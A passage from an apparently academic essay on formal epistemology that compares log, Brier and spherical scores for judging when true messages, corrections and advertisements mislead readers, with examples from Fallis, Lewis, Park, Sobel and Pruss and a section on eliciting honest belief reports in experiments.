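A true message that rules out a falsehood can't mislead a reader who thinks the truth is at least as likely as each remaining falsehood, however many hypotheses there are. It may mislead readers who already favour a falsehood it doesn't rule out, and public corrections often have many such readers.

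### Whether it matters how people divide credence among falsehoods

In a 2015 blog post that Dunn quotes, Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield share McCutcheon's view that only credence in the truth should affect the score. They call it "Falsity Distributions Don't Matter". If they are right, we have to use the partition log score, and an eliminating message can never mislead.

Dunn thinks they are wrong. He starts from two ideals, giving more credence to truths and giving less to falsehoods. Suppose two people both give the truth no credence, but one is certain of a single falsehood while the other spreads her credence over several. They do equally badly on the first ideal, but the person who spread her credence does better on the second because she gives very little to any one falsehood. Dunn therefore accepts that the detective became less accurate when she put 3/4 of her credence on Dick.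 He doesn't say exactly how much concentration is too much, and thinks reasonable scoring rules can differ on this.

Schoenfield has since changed her mind, and her argument about bets on false propositions, described earlier, favours an even spread.

Lewis and Fallis accept, for the sake of argument, that the spread matters. If the detective had moved all of Harry's 3/7 to Dick and left Tom at 1/7, they would agree that she had become less accurate. But they object to how much weight the Brier score gives the spread when credence in the truth has gone up.

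They support this with an abstract example, which we can restate using a drug. Suppose the drug harms both the liver and the kidneys. A doctor has a credence of 1/2 that it harms only the liver, and 1/6 each that it harms only the kidneys, both organs or neither. She then learns, correctly, that it harms the liver. Her credence that it harms both rises from 1/6 to 1/4, and her credence that it harms only the liver rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

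The doctor has ruled out two falsehoods, including the one furthest from the truth, and none of her credence has moved further from the truth. Yet her Brier score worsens from 1 to 1.125. Her score also worsens, from 0.556 to 0.563, if we score the two organs separately, as Dunn recommends. She is now right about the liver, but her credence that the kidneys are safe has risen from 2/3 to 3/4.

Whether she is worse off may depend on what she does next, and the same is true of the detective. Suppose the detective arrests anyone she thinks is more than 70% likely to be guilty. Before she heard about Harry, she would have arrested nobody, but now she arrests Dick, who is innocent. If her threshold were 40%, she would have arrested both Dick and Harry before the message, so the message would have saved Harry from arrest.

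This casts doubt on the third step of Lewis and Fallis's argument. The evidence was neutral between Tom and Dick, but it doesn't follow that raising her credence in both was neutral for her accuracy, or that her higher credence in Dick's guilt was harmless. Their principle is much more convincing as a claim that the message was good evidence than as a claim that it improved every reader's beliefs.

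### Comparing credences by ratio or by difference

Park's *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness* questions the same step. The news about Harry multiplied the detective's credences in Tom and Dick by the same factor, but it raised her credence in Tom by only 0.107 and her credence in Dick by 0.321. The news therefore favoured Dick if we compare differences instead of ratios.

Each comparison gives a monotonicity principle, a condition under which beliefs must not become less accurate. The ratio version applies when no falsehood's credence grows by a larger factor than the truth's, and the difference version applies when none grows by a larger amount. Lewis and Fallis's principle is closely related to the ratio version. Park works out which scores satisfy each version.

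| Score | Ratio version | Difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Log, partition | Yes | Yes |
| Spherical, partition | Yes | No |
| Brier | No | Yes |
| Log, each hypothesis separately | No | Yes |
| Spherical, each hypothesis separately | No | No |

For example, suppose a detective's credences move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for Tom, Dick and Harry to 0.75, 0.25 and 0. No falsehood has gained more credence than the truth, but her partition spherical score worsens from 0.047 to 0.051. Anyone who rejects the Brier score for violating the ratio version needs a reason to prefer ratios to differences, since the spherical score violates the difference version.

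Park argues against ratios with an example about cards. Someone draws a card from a shuffled deck, and you hold a lottery ticket that can win only if the card is a heart. The card is a heart, and your ticket wins. Before finding this out, you learn that the card isn't black, which doubles your credence in each remaining possibility. If your ticket had a one in two chance of winning given a heart, your Brier score improves from 1.094 to 0.875. If it had a one in a hundred chance, your score worsens from 1.369 to 1.485. The message improves your score when this chance is above about 0.15 and worsens it when the chance is lower.

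Park thinks a good score should behave like this. "The card is a heart and my ticket wins" is a much more specific claim than "the card is a diamond", so learning that the card isn't black seems to support the first claim less than the second. A score that satisfies the ratio version must count the news that the card isn't black as harmless, however unlikely the win was.

But comparing differences also has an odd consequence, because it would classify evidence that points to Tom over Dick as neutral, and neutral evidence as pointing to Dick. For the news about Harry to count as neutral between Tom and Dick, it would have to add 3/14 to the detective's credence in each one's guilt, taking her to 5/14 for Tom and 9/14 for Dick. A Bayesian would reach those credences only if the news were 5/3 times as likely with Tom guilty as with Dick guilty.

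Park also proposes a weaker principle that all strictly proper scores satisfy. Under this principle, an eliminating message must improve accuracy only when the reader thinks all the surviving hypotheses are equally likely. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't cover any of the cases that Lewis and Fallis and their critics disagree about. Lewis and colleagues don't address Park's argument in their 2024 paper. So far, Park has shown that Elimination needs a better defence, but not that an accuracy score should violate it, as the Brier score does.

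### A false lead that improves the Brier score

A score that gives weight to how credence is spread can also make a bad message look good. Suppose a detective has credences of 0.30 for Tom, 0.68 for Dick and 0.02 for Harry. A witness truthfully reports that footprints at the scene match Harry's boots, but doesn't mention that Harry was there the day before. The detective's credences become 0.25 for Tom and 0.375 each for Dick and Harry.

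| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.204 | 1.386 |
| Spherical | 0.597 | 0.574 |
| Brier | 0.953 | 0.844 |

The report lowered her credence in the truth and made her seriously suspect a man she had almost cleared. The log score counts it as misleading, but the other two count it as helpful. Her total credence in falsehoods rose from 0.70 to 0.75, but *C* fell from 0.94 to 0.50 because she became less confident that Dick did it. The partition spherical score always rewards an eliminating message, but it also rewards this false lead.

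The Brier score's verdict has some merit. If the detective would arrest anyone he thought at least 60% likely to be guilty, the footprints saved Dick from a wrongful arrest. But they did so by casting suspicion on another innocent man. A friend of Tom's could have reported them for that reason, and a regulator who judged the witness by the Brier score would see no reason to investigate.

### Rating corrections

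Suppose contaminated lettuce has caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The public gives a credence of 0.5 to chicken, 0.3 to eggs and 0.2 to lettuce. A health agency correctly announces that eggs were not the cause, and people's credences become 0.71 for chicken and 0.29 for lettuce. Their Brier score worsens from 0.98 to 1.02, while their log score improves from 1.61 to 1.25. Anyone who ranked announcements by the change in Brier score would put this one below an announcement that changed no one's credences.

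The partition log score is therefore better for rating corrections. Someone who needs the Brier score for other reasons can report the total credence in falsehoods separately from the credence in the most popular falsehood. Here the total fell from 0.80 to 0.71, so the announcement brought people closer to the truth. But credence in chicken rose from 0.50 to 0.71, so the agency knows to investigate and talk about chicken next. Even by the log score, the agency has a shortfall if it already knew that lettuce was to blame and could have said so.

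Averaging over many corrections helps only if readers' credences are well calibrated, meaning that things they think 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. The surviving hypothesis they favour will then often be right, and the gains in those cases will outweigh the occasional penalties. Readers who have seen a lot of false information are unlikely to be so well calibrated, so a Brier average could understate the value of the corrections they receive.

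All of this assumes that readers learn nothing from a correction except that one hypothesis is false. They may also draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of what to rule out. Suppose the first detective has an informant who knows who did it but refuses to name the culprit or discuss Tom. The informant will, however, clear either Dick or Harry. He has to clear Harry if Dick is guilty, and he picks one of the two at random if Tom is guilty. He is therefore twice as likely to clear Harry if Dick did it as if Tom did.

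A detective who knows this should leave her credence in Tom at 1/7 and raise her credence in Dick to 6/7. The arithmetic is the same as in the Monty Hall problem, where a game-show host opens a door he knows has no prize behind it. The statement that Harry is innocent leaves her log score at 1.95 and worsens her Brier score from 1.10 to 1.47.

The result can be worse. Suppose that when Tom is guilty, the informant clears Harry only one time in ten and otherwise clears Dick. If the informant clears Harry, the detective's credence in Tom falls to 1/31, and her log score worsens to 3.43. A true statement that rules out a falsehood has now misled her by all three rules, because she also took it as evidence that Dick is guilty. A rater can check whether this has happened with real readers by comparing their relative confidence in the surviving hypotheses before and after the correction. This detective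 went from thinking Dick three times as likely as Tom to be guilty to thinking him thirty times as likely.

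## Judging a message that improves some beliefs and worsens others

Most messages affect more than one belief, and even a helpful message often makes at least one of them less accurate. To judge whether such a message misled its receiver, we have to decide how much loss of accuracy in some beliefs outweighs the gain in others.

### Skyrms's strict rule

Under Skyrms's definition, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. The definition works with two states, because one probability can't rise unless the other falls, but Fallis and Lewis show that it fails with three or more.

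In their main example, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You turn over the third and find nothing, so your credences go from 1/3 for each cup to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Whichever of the two remaining cups hides the ball, your credence in the other has risen, so Skyrms's rule counts the observation as misleading, even though you learned only that the ball isn't under the third cup. The same thing happens whenever a message rules out one falsehood and leaves the ratios among the other hypotheses unchanged, provided another falsehood remains possible.

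The rule also gives strange results when one message follows another. Suppose the ball is under the first cup, and some evidence moves your credences from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The evidence misleads you by Skyrms's rule, because your credence in the second cup has risen. Evidence that then returned your credences to their original values would also mislead you, because your credence in the third cup would rise.

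Suppose that instead of moving back, you go on from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). By Skyrms's rule, this step misleads you too, because your credence in the third cup rises from 1/5 to 1/4. But the two steps together raise your credence in the truth and lower your credence in both falsehoods, so a single message with the same effect would not be misleading. The second message misleads you even though you have already received the first. As Fallis and Lewis point out, this differs from cases where two misleading messages add up to a helpful one because the second would mislead only someone who hadn't received the first.

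A scoring rule avoids these problems by giving each set of credences a single number. If a shift worsens the score, reversing it must improve the score by the same amount.

| Credences in the three cups | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.667 | 0.423 |
| 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 0.916 | 0.560 | 0.333 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.184 |

Skyrms used his rule to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible because it would defeat itself. He described a game in which every signal counts as deceptive under the rule, even at equilibrium. But each signal rules out a false state, and raises the probability of another false state only as a side effect. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, Fallis argues that nobody in the game is misled, so the game doesn't refute Kant.

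If we applied Skyrms's rule to everything a person believes, it would count nearly every true message as misleading. As Pruss (2021) explains in *Misleadingness simpliciter*, anyone who believes a falsehood and then learns an unrelated truth will usually come to believe the conjunction of the two, which is a new false belief. The same happens with credences. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.5 that a drug works and a credence of 0.6 that the company's founder studied chemistry, which he did not. When she learns that the drug works, her credence that it works *and* that the founder studied chemistry doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

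This does her no real harm. In another post, Pruss suggests that misleading evidence is a serious problem only when it greatly shifts someone's credence in an important hypothesis. One example is a study in which, by chance or error, a quack cancer cure does better than the best medication.

### The net effect

Pruss calls a truth "misleading simpliciter" if learning it makes a person's beliefs worse overall, so that their total inaccuracy score rises. This rise is the change defined earlier, with the truth as the target and the prior as the comparison. Under a strictly proper score, people expect to benefit from learning the result of an observation, so a typical truth won't be misleading in this sense, but some will.

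For example, suppose a billion people have taken a highly beneficial medication. You pick 100,000 of them at random and check how many died in the week after they took it. About 200,000 of the billion would die in any given week, so you should expect about 20 deaths in your sample. By an extraordinary coincidence, you find 50,000. You now correctly believe that half of your sample died, but you also falsely believe that the medication is very dangerous.

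Pruss thinks you are worse off in this case, and it is hard to disagree. The fact about the sample matters only as evidence about the medication, and that evidence happens to be misleading. Simply counting beliefs would give a draw, because you gain one true belief and one false one.

Pruss uses this example to accuse Lewis and Fallis of choosing a measure of accuracy that rules out misleading truths. They accept that five heads in a row can mislead someone about a fair coin, and their Elimination principle applies only when a message leaves the ratios among the surviving hypotheses unchanged. But whether the ratios change depends on how finely we divide the hypotheses, so the accusation is fairer than it first seems.

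Suppose a drug doesn't work, but its first trial comes out positive, as a quarter of trials of a useless drug do. A doctor who started at even odds moves to 0.75 for "works", since three-quarters of trials of an effective drug are positive. If we score only "works" and "doesn't work", her log score worsens from 0.693 to 1.386. But we could instead score these four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Credence after |
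|---|---|---|
| Works, and the trial is positive | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Works, and the trial is negative | 0.125 | 0 |
| Doesn't work, and the trial is positive (true) | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Doesn't work, and the trial is negative | 0.375 | 0 |

The trial has now ruled out two falsehoods and left the ratio between the other hypotheses at three to one, so Elimination applies. The log score improves from 2.079 to 1.386 because the doctor has learned the trial's result, even though the doctor is now more wrong about the drug. The Brier score worsens from 1.063 to 1.125.

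Pruss is therefore right about the log score when the scored hypotheses are specific enough to include the content of the message. In that case, no true message can count as misleading for a receiver who updates on it by conditionalization. To avoid this, anyone using the log score should leave the trial result out of the scored hypotheses, unless the doctor cares about it for its own sake.

The medication example also suggests how a warning could help. Suppose one completely reliable friend tells you that half the sample died, and another tells you that this fact is badly misleading about something important. Pruss considers what to do if you can't work out the full Bayesian response to both statements. You could become certain of everything the first statement entails, reject everything it contradicts, and leave your other credences unchanged. You would then believe that half the sample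 died without changing your mind about the medication.

None of your beliefs would be further from the truth than before, but your credences would break the laws of probability. You might be certain about the sample and 1% confident that the medication is harmful, yet give the two together far less than 1%. Pruss concludes that inconsistent credences can sometimes be reasonable. What a true message entails can't mislead you, so a warning should focus on the further conclusions readers are likely to draw.

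### An advertisement that breaks even

Sometimes the gains and losses are so close that the verdict depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a car is safe but unreliable. An advertisement raises a buyer's credence that it is safe from 0.5 to 0.9, and her credence that it is reliable from 0.5 to 0.7. The table shows the change in her penalty for each proposition, scored separately. A positive number means her score got worse.

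| | Change for "safe" | Change for "reliable" | Total change | Weight on reliability that would produce a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.588 | +0.511 | −0.077 | 1.15 |
| Brier | −0.240 | +0.240 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Spherical | −0.287 | +0.313 | +0.026 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, the advertisement is helpful by the log score, which improves from 1.386 to 1.309, but misleading by the spherical score. Her Brier score stays at exactly 0.50. The last column shows the reliability weight at which the gain and the loss cancel out when safety has a weight of 1. If reliability has a weight above 1.15, the advertisement is misleading by the log score too.

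Levinstein's account of scoring rules as averages over the decisions people might face explains the disagreement. If the buyer would let her teenage son drive the car once she was at least 80% sure it was safe, the advertisement leads her to the right decision. But it leads her to the wrong one if she would rely on the car for a long commute once she was 60% sure it was reliable.

The advertisement corrects her decisions about safety at every threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, and causes wrong decisions about reliability at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. It corrects more mistakes than it causes, but the ones it causes are worse on average. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, and the two effects happen to cancel out. The log score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0.9, where the advertisement only helps, while the spherical score gives extra weight to those near 0.5.

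The tie also depends on scoring the propositions separately. Suppose the buyer considers the two questions unrelated, and we instead score her credences in the four combinations of safe or unsafe and reliable or unreliable. Her log score is the same as under separate scoring, but the message now worsens her Brier score from 0.75 to 0.94, because it raises her credence in the false combination "safe and reliable" to 0.63.

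### Moving straight towards the target

A change in belief is an improvement under every strictly proper score if it moves the receiver's belief in a straight line towards the target belief without going past it.

Let *t* be the target, *q* the receiver's old belief and *r* her new one. Moving in a straight line means that

*r* = (1 − λ)*q* + λ*t*

for some λ above 0 and no greater than 1. Write E(*b*, *a*) for the inaccuracy that someone with belief *b* expects from belief *a*. Because *r* is a mixture of *q* and *t*, expectations under *r* are the same mixture of expectations under *q* and *t*. Strict propriety requires someone with belief *r* to expect less inaccuracy from *r* than from *q*, so E(*r*, *r*) − E(*r*, *q*) is negative. Splitting it into its two parts gives

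(1 − λ)[E(*q*, *r*) − E(*q*, *q*)] + λ[E(*t*, *r*) − E(*t*, *q*)] < 0

The first bracket can't be negative, because someone with belief *q* expects *q* to do best. The second bracket must therefore be negative. The second bracket equals the change in the gap, since the entropy of the target cancels out, so the gap has shrunk under any strictly proper rule. If the target is the truth, the receiver's actual score has improved.

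If the ball is under the first cup, going from equal credences to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is a move of this kind. It goes a quarter of the way to certainty in the truth and multiplies both false credences by 3/4. Going from equal credences to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) does not follow the straight line towards certainty in the truth. The log, Brier and spherical scores all improve, but a Brier score with nearly all its weight on the second cup would worsen, because the penalty for that cup rises from 0.111 to 0.160.

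Sobel proves a similar result about decisions. If a receiver's belief moves along the straight line towards certainty in the truth and she then takes the action that seems best to her, she never does worse in the true state than she would have before, whatever her preferences. He also proves that if her new belief is off the line, there is some decision she would have made better with her old belief. For example, someone offered a bet for 38 cents that pays a dollar if the ball is under the second cup will refuse it when her credence in that is 1/3, but will accept it and lose when her credence is 2/5.

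This result also explains why the rules gave different answers in some earlier cases. With two hypotheses, all beliefs lie on a single line, so a belief can leave the straight path to the target only by moving away from the target or past it. The report of three negative trials moved the credulous doctor's belief from 0.5 to 0.036, past the target of 0.25, and the rules gave different answers about whether it had misled her.

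### Sobel's two orderings

A message that is strongly deceptive in Sobel's sense leaves the receiver further back on this straight line than another message would have, so the other message would have scored better under every strictly proper score. Strong deception is rare with three or more states, so Sobel also defines a weaker kind that applies much more often.

A message *m* is deceptive in the weaker sense if the beliefs it produces are a mixture of the beliefs another message *n* would have produced and some beliefs ρ that give the truth zero credence.

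belief after *m* = *p* × belief after *n* + (1 − *p*) × ρ

Here *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and *n* must leave the truth with some credence.

Sobel shows that this is equivalent to a condition on ratios. For each state with nonzero credence after *n*, the ratio is the credence after *m* divided by the credence after *n*. The message *m* is deceptive if the two beliefs differ and no state has a smaller ratio than the true state.

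Since ρ gives the true state no credence, *p* must equal that state's ratio. Subtracting *p* times the second belief from the first leaves (1 − *p*)ρ, which can't be negative for any state, so every other ratio must be at least *p*.

Fallis and Lewis use almost the same comparison in the ratio version of monotonicity, discussed earlier, which applies when no falsehood's credence grows by a larger factor than the truth's. When a receiver conditionalizes, the credence in each hypothesis is multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The divisor is the same for every hypothesis, so the principle applies when the evidence is at least as likely under the truth as under any falsehood. Park traces this reasoning to the law of likelihood, which says that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.

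The main difference is that Fallis and Lewis use the comparison to test scoring rules, rejecting those that conflict with it, while Sobel uses it to define deception without a scoring rule.

Sobel's weaker ordering can therefore contradict the Brier score. Suppose an informant could clear Harry of the murder that Tom committed, but says nothing. The detective draws no conclusion from his silence and keeps her credences of 1/7 for Tom and 3/7 each for Dick and Harry. If the informant had cleared Harry, she would have moved to 1/4, 3/4 and 0. Her actual credences fit Sobel's formula with *p* = 4/7:

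(1/7, 3/7, 3/7) = 4/7 × (1/4, 3/4, 0) + 3/7 × (0, 0, 1)

So the silence was deceptive in the weaker sense, even though her Brier score is slightly better if the informant stays silent.

Another of Sobel's results helps explain the conflict. Suppose each state has its own correct action, which benefits the receiver only in that state, and a wrong action brings neither gain nor loss. For such a receiver, a message that is deceptive in the weaker sense never leads to a better result than the alternative, leaving aside ties between actions. A detective who has to charge one of the three men, and gains only by charging the right one, can't lose by learning that Harry is innocent. But a detective who can wait for more evidence could lose, because the news might make her confident enough to charge Dick.

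The weaker ordering is therefore reasonable when people have to pick one option and all mistakes are equally bad. Sobel suspects that it counts too many messages as deceptive. He also points out that both of his definitions treat all false states alike. If states are numbers, he suggests, someone who splits their credence between the two values next to the true one might count as closer to the truth than someone who splits it between values two steps away.

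In other cases the weaker ordering does not rank the two beliefs, even when the common scores agree. In Park's example, someone starts with a credence of 1/4 in each of four hypotheses, the first of which is true. New evidence changes her credences to 1/3, 1/6, 5/12 and 0. The truth has gained credence, but the third hypothesis has gained more, and Park thinks it is unclear whether she is better off. Sobel's ratios rank neither belief as further from the truth, but her log score improves from 1.39 to 1.10, her Brier score from 0.75 to 0.65 and her spherical score from 0.50 to 0.40.

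### When the truth loses credence and a falsehood disappears

Fallis and Lewis work through a harder case in the game where three equally common types of female signal to males. This time, terrestrial females send signal M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 otherwise. Amphibious females send M2 with probability 7/9 and M1 otherwise. Aquatic females always send M3.

If an amphibious female sends M1, the male's credence in the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and his credence that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 7/9. But he also correctly rules out that she is aquatic. Sobel's ratios don't settle whether he is better or worse off, because his credence in the truth has fallen relative to one falsehood and risen relative to the other.

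Fallis and Lewis conclude, without choosing a scoring rule, that the signal misled him. They do this by comparing both of his beliefs with a third, in which he gives probability 2/3 to terrestrial, 1/3 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic.

| Credence in terrestrial, amphibious (true) and aquatic | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (before the signal) | 1.099 | 0.667 | 0.423 |
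| 2/3, 1/3, 0 (for comparison) | 1.099 | 0.889 | 0.553 |
| 7/9, 2/9, 0 (after the signal) | 1.504 | 1.210 | 0.725 |

The male's belief after the signal is worse than the comparison belief, because it gives less credence to the truth and no less to either falsehood. His belief before the signal is at least as good as the comparison belief, because it gives the truth the same credence and spreads the rest evenly between the two falsehoods. Philosophers disagree about whether an even spread improves accuracy, but nobody in this debate argues that it reduces accuracy. So his belief must have been better before the signal than after it.

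The step about spreading credence assumes that the two falsehoods are equally far from the truth, so Dunn's point that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others limits the argument. Suppose the same credences were about the side effects of a drug that has none. A doctor starts with credence 1/3 in each of none, mild and severe, and a message moves her to 2/9, 7/9 and 0. Her ranked score worsens from 0.556 to 0.605, so the message still misled her. But if we gave "at most mild" more than 1.44 times the weight of "none", her score would improve, because ruling out severe side effects would count for more.

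The signalling example also belongs to the same family as the game with the cups. Suppose terrestrial females send M1 *k* times as often as amphibious females do, and aquatic females never send it. A male who receives M1 then has a credence of 1/(1 + *k*) that the sender is amphibious. Here is how M1 affects him when an amphibious female sends it.

| *k* | Credence in the truth after M1 | Log | Spherical | Brier |
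|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 1.4 | 0.417 | Helps | Helps | Misleads |
| 1.7 | 0.370 | Helps | Misleads | Misleads |
| 3.5 | 0.222 | Misleads | Misleads | Misleads |

When *k* is 1, the male's credences change exactly as yours did when you found the third cup empty. Fallis and Lewis analyse the case where *k* is 3.5. The scoring rules disagree about whether the signal misleads him when *k* is between 1.37 and 2. It starts to mislead him by the Brier score when *k* passes 1.37, by the spherical score when *k* passes 1.41, and by the log score when *k* passes 2.

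### Reaching and reporting a verdict

Fallis and Lewis expect the proposed measures of accuracy to agree in most cases. For a reader who starts with equal credences in three hypotheses, the log and Brier scores disagree about only 4% of the beliefs she could end up with, counting all of them equally. So it makes sense to check whether the measures agree before arguing about which is correct. Once the propositions and their weights are fixed, a measurer can proceed as follows.

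1. Look at each proposition separately. If some credences have moved towards the target without passing it and none of the others has changed, the message helped, under any strictly proper rule and any positive weights.
2. If the scored hypotheses form a partition and the target is the truth, compare how much each credence grew. Park's results imply that the log, Brier and spherical scores can't get worse if no falsehood grew by a larger factor or a larger amount than the truth did. If the truth started out at least as likely as every falsehood, it is enough to check the factors.
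3. Otherwise, calculate all three scores. If they agree, report the verdict along with the propositions and weights that produced it.
4. If they disagree, report the change for each proposition and the weights that would tip the verdict. To find the tipping weight under a given rule, add up the improvements and divide by the total of the losses.

For the car advertisement, the report could read: "The advertisement raised buyers' credence in a true claim about safety by 0.4 and in a false claim about reliability by 0.2. By all three rules, it misled them if reliability matters more than 1.15 times as much as safety, and helped them if reliability matters less than 0.92 times as much." A buyer who cares mostly about reliability can then reach a different conclusion from one who cares mostly about safety.

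Comparing a message with a better one the sender could have sent sometimes settles a question that comparing it with the prior leaves open. Suppose the carmaker could have advertised the car's safety without mentioning reliability, which would have left the buyer at 0.9 for "safe" and 0.5 for "reliable". The actual advertisement did just as well on safety and worse on reliability, so it has a shortfall under every strictly proper rule, whatever positive weights we choose. By the log score with equal weights, the shortfall is 0.511 nats. The carmaker can't defend the false impression about reliability by pointing to the accurate one about safety, because it could have created the accurate impression without the false one.

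## Estimating the measure from reported beliefs

So far we have stipulated or calculated every credence. To find out what real readers believe, we have to ask them, and their answers will be rounded, noisy and sometimes insincere.

### A three-group experiment

Suppose a regulator tests the drug company's announcement on 300 doctors, randomly assigned to three groups of 100. The first group reads nothing, the second reads the announcement about the two successful trials, and the third reads all five results. Each doctor then reports a probability that the drug works. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference too large to be due to chance comes from what the doctors read.

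The third group's reports estimate the full-information posterior. If the average belief is 0.5 in the group without the announcement, 0.8 in the group with it, and 0.3 in the third group, the KL divergence from the third group's average is 0.082 nats without the announcement and 0.583 nats with it, an increase of 0.500 nats.

The first group's reports provide an estimate of the prior if its doctors have never heard of the trials, and of the belief after silence if they know the company ran trials but published none. To estimate the shortfall, she needs a fourth group that reads a better announcement.

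Readers in the third group can misread the five results, just as readers in the second group can misread the two. The third group's average is therefore closer to what readers would believe under semi-ideal conditions, which is Tarsney's target, than to what they would believe if they updated correctly. If the regulator knows how often effective and useless drugs succeed in trials, she can also calculate the correct posterior, which is 0.25 for a doctor who starts at even odds.

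A harder problem is that no doctor belongs to two groups. A sceptic and an enthusiast would hold different beliefs after reading everything, but the regulator never sees what a doctor in the second group would have believed in the third. Suppose reports in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.15. The average squared gap between each doctor's belief and that doctor's own target could then be anything from 0.25 to 0.34, depending on how closely the two beliefs go together. (Squared gaps here count one proposition, so they are half the Brier gaps given earlier.)

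To settle this, the regulator can then show the second group the other three results and ask again, so that each doctor supplies both a belief and a target. If the second group's final answers differ on average from the third group's, the announcement probably influenced how the doctors interpreted the other results, and the third group gives the better target.

### Paying for honest answers

Paying people by a strictly proper score gives them a reason to report what they believe. But if a researcher pays people according to their Brier scores, those who dislike risk may shade their reports towards 0.5 to make the payment more predictable. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid this by making the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. In the usual version, someone who reports a probability *q* wins with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true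 and 1 − *q*² if it is false. If her real credence is *p*, then

overall chance of winning = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, the squared gap between what she believes and what she says. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should therefore report her true belief, whatever her attitude to risk. Hossain and Okui found that this rule worked better than paying by the Brier score. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) obtained the same result in *Replication*, where each participant faced only one of the two rules.

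A small lie barely lowers the chance of winning, though. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, consider someone with a credence of 0.8. Reporting it honestly gives her an 84% chance of winning, and reporting 0.7 gives her 83%. If the claim is false, the lie raises her chance of winning from 36% to 51%, which may appeal to someone who wants insurance.

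Danz and colleagues told participants the exact probability that a computer had chosen a red urn and asked them to report it back. When the screen displayed the chances of winning, 41.5% of the reports were wrong, and the errors tended towards 0.5. Another group knew only that an honest report gave the best chance of winning. In that group, 21.7% of the reports were wrong, and the errors showed no tendency towards 0.5. Only one of the 60 participants in this group asked for the payment details, which were available at the end.

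Shading reports towards the middle makes messages look less misleading than they are. If every doctor moved her report a third of the way to 0.5, every squared gap would shrink to 4/9 of its true size. Shading can also hide differences between groups. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women when the payment figures were hidden, but not when participants could see them.

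In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel found much less misreporting. They asked participants for the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red, and 96.6% of individuals paid by the binarized rule answered 60%. Other questions were answered by pairs, whose chat messages showed Healy and Kagel what the pair believed before it submitted an answer. Only 8 of the 61 pairs paid by the binarized rule ever departed from a belief they had stated. Healy and Kagel suspect that the slider in the earlier experiment encouraged inexact answers.

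They also tried the absolute-difference rule, which rewards overconfidence. About 90% of individuals still gave the honest answer of 60% for the jar, so honesty doesn't always depend on a proper payment rule, at least for easy questions. In an online experiment, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, 2026) found larger errors under the binarized rule than when they didn't pay people for accuracy.

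An honest report can still be a bad estimate of what the evidence supports. In Healy and Kagel's experiment, pairs of participants updated on two draws from an urn, and about 95% of the pairs paid by the binarized rule missed the exact Bayesian answer, mostly because they were confused.

The regulator's safest course is to tell doctors that honest reports pay best and to keep the payment figures off the answer screen. She should also include a question with a known answer, like the one about the jar. If doctors report 0.55 when the answer is 0.6, their other reports may also be too close to 0.5.

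### Averaging the beliefs or averaging the scores

Suppose half the readers of a message give a true claim a credence of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Their average belief is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25, but their individual squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. If everyone had started at 0.5, someone who scored only the average belief would conclude that the message had no effect, though it badly misled half its readers.

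The difference between the two figures is the variance of the beliefs, here 0.16:

average squared error = squared error of the average belief + variance of the beliefs

The log score has the same problem. Scoring the average belief gives 0.69, while averaging the individual scores gives 1.20. Absolute differences give 0.5 either way, but only because that rule never penalises this kind of spread.

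The regulator's change of +0.500 nats came from the doctors' average beliefs, so it leaves out any disagreement the announcement caused among them. Averaging individual scores would include that disagreement, but it would also include random errors in reporting. If everyone believes 0.5 but reports it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.26. This extra 0.01 cancels out of the change as long as reports are equally noisy with and without the message.

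### Gaps that come from sampling noise

Two groups with the same beliefs will rarely have the same average report, and squaring turns any difference into a positive gap. Suppose each group contains 50 readers whose reports have a standard deviation of 0.3. The sampling variance of each average is 0.3²/50, or 0.0018. Even if the message led readers to the same beliefs as the full evidence, the estimated squared gap would average 0.0036, as if the groups differed by 6 percentage points.

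A regulator who tested fifty such harmless advertisements would find two or three with squared gaps above 0.014, which would wrongly suggest that they had moved readers 12 points from the target. To remove the bias, she can subtract the estimated sampling variance of both averages from each squared gap. Some corrected gaps will be negative, and she should leave them that way when she averages over advertisements, because rounding them up to zero would bring back part of the bias.

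The change in the squared gap is less biased by sampling noise, because the third group's noise affects both gaps equally and cancels out on average. The remaining bias is the message group's sampling variance minus the no-message group's. With 50 readers in the message group and 1,000 in the no-message group, a harmless message would appear to increase the squared gap by 0.0017. The bias disappears when the two groups have equal size and spread.

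Sampling error also biases the shortfall upward, because the shortfall uses the smallest of several estimated gaps. Suppose the regulator tests ten alternative messages that are exactly as good as the actual one, and estimates each gap with a standard error of 0.02. The smallest estimate will be about 0.03 too low on average, so the actual message will seem to have a shortfall. She can avoid this by using half of the readers to choose the best alternative and the other half to measure its gap.

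### Reports of zero

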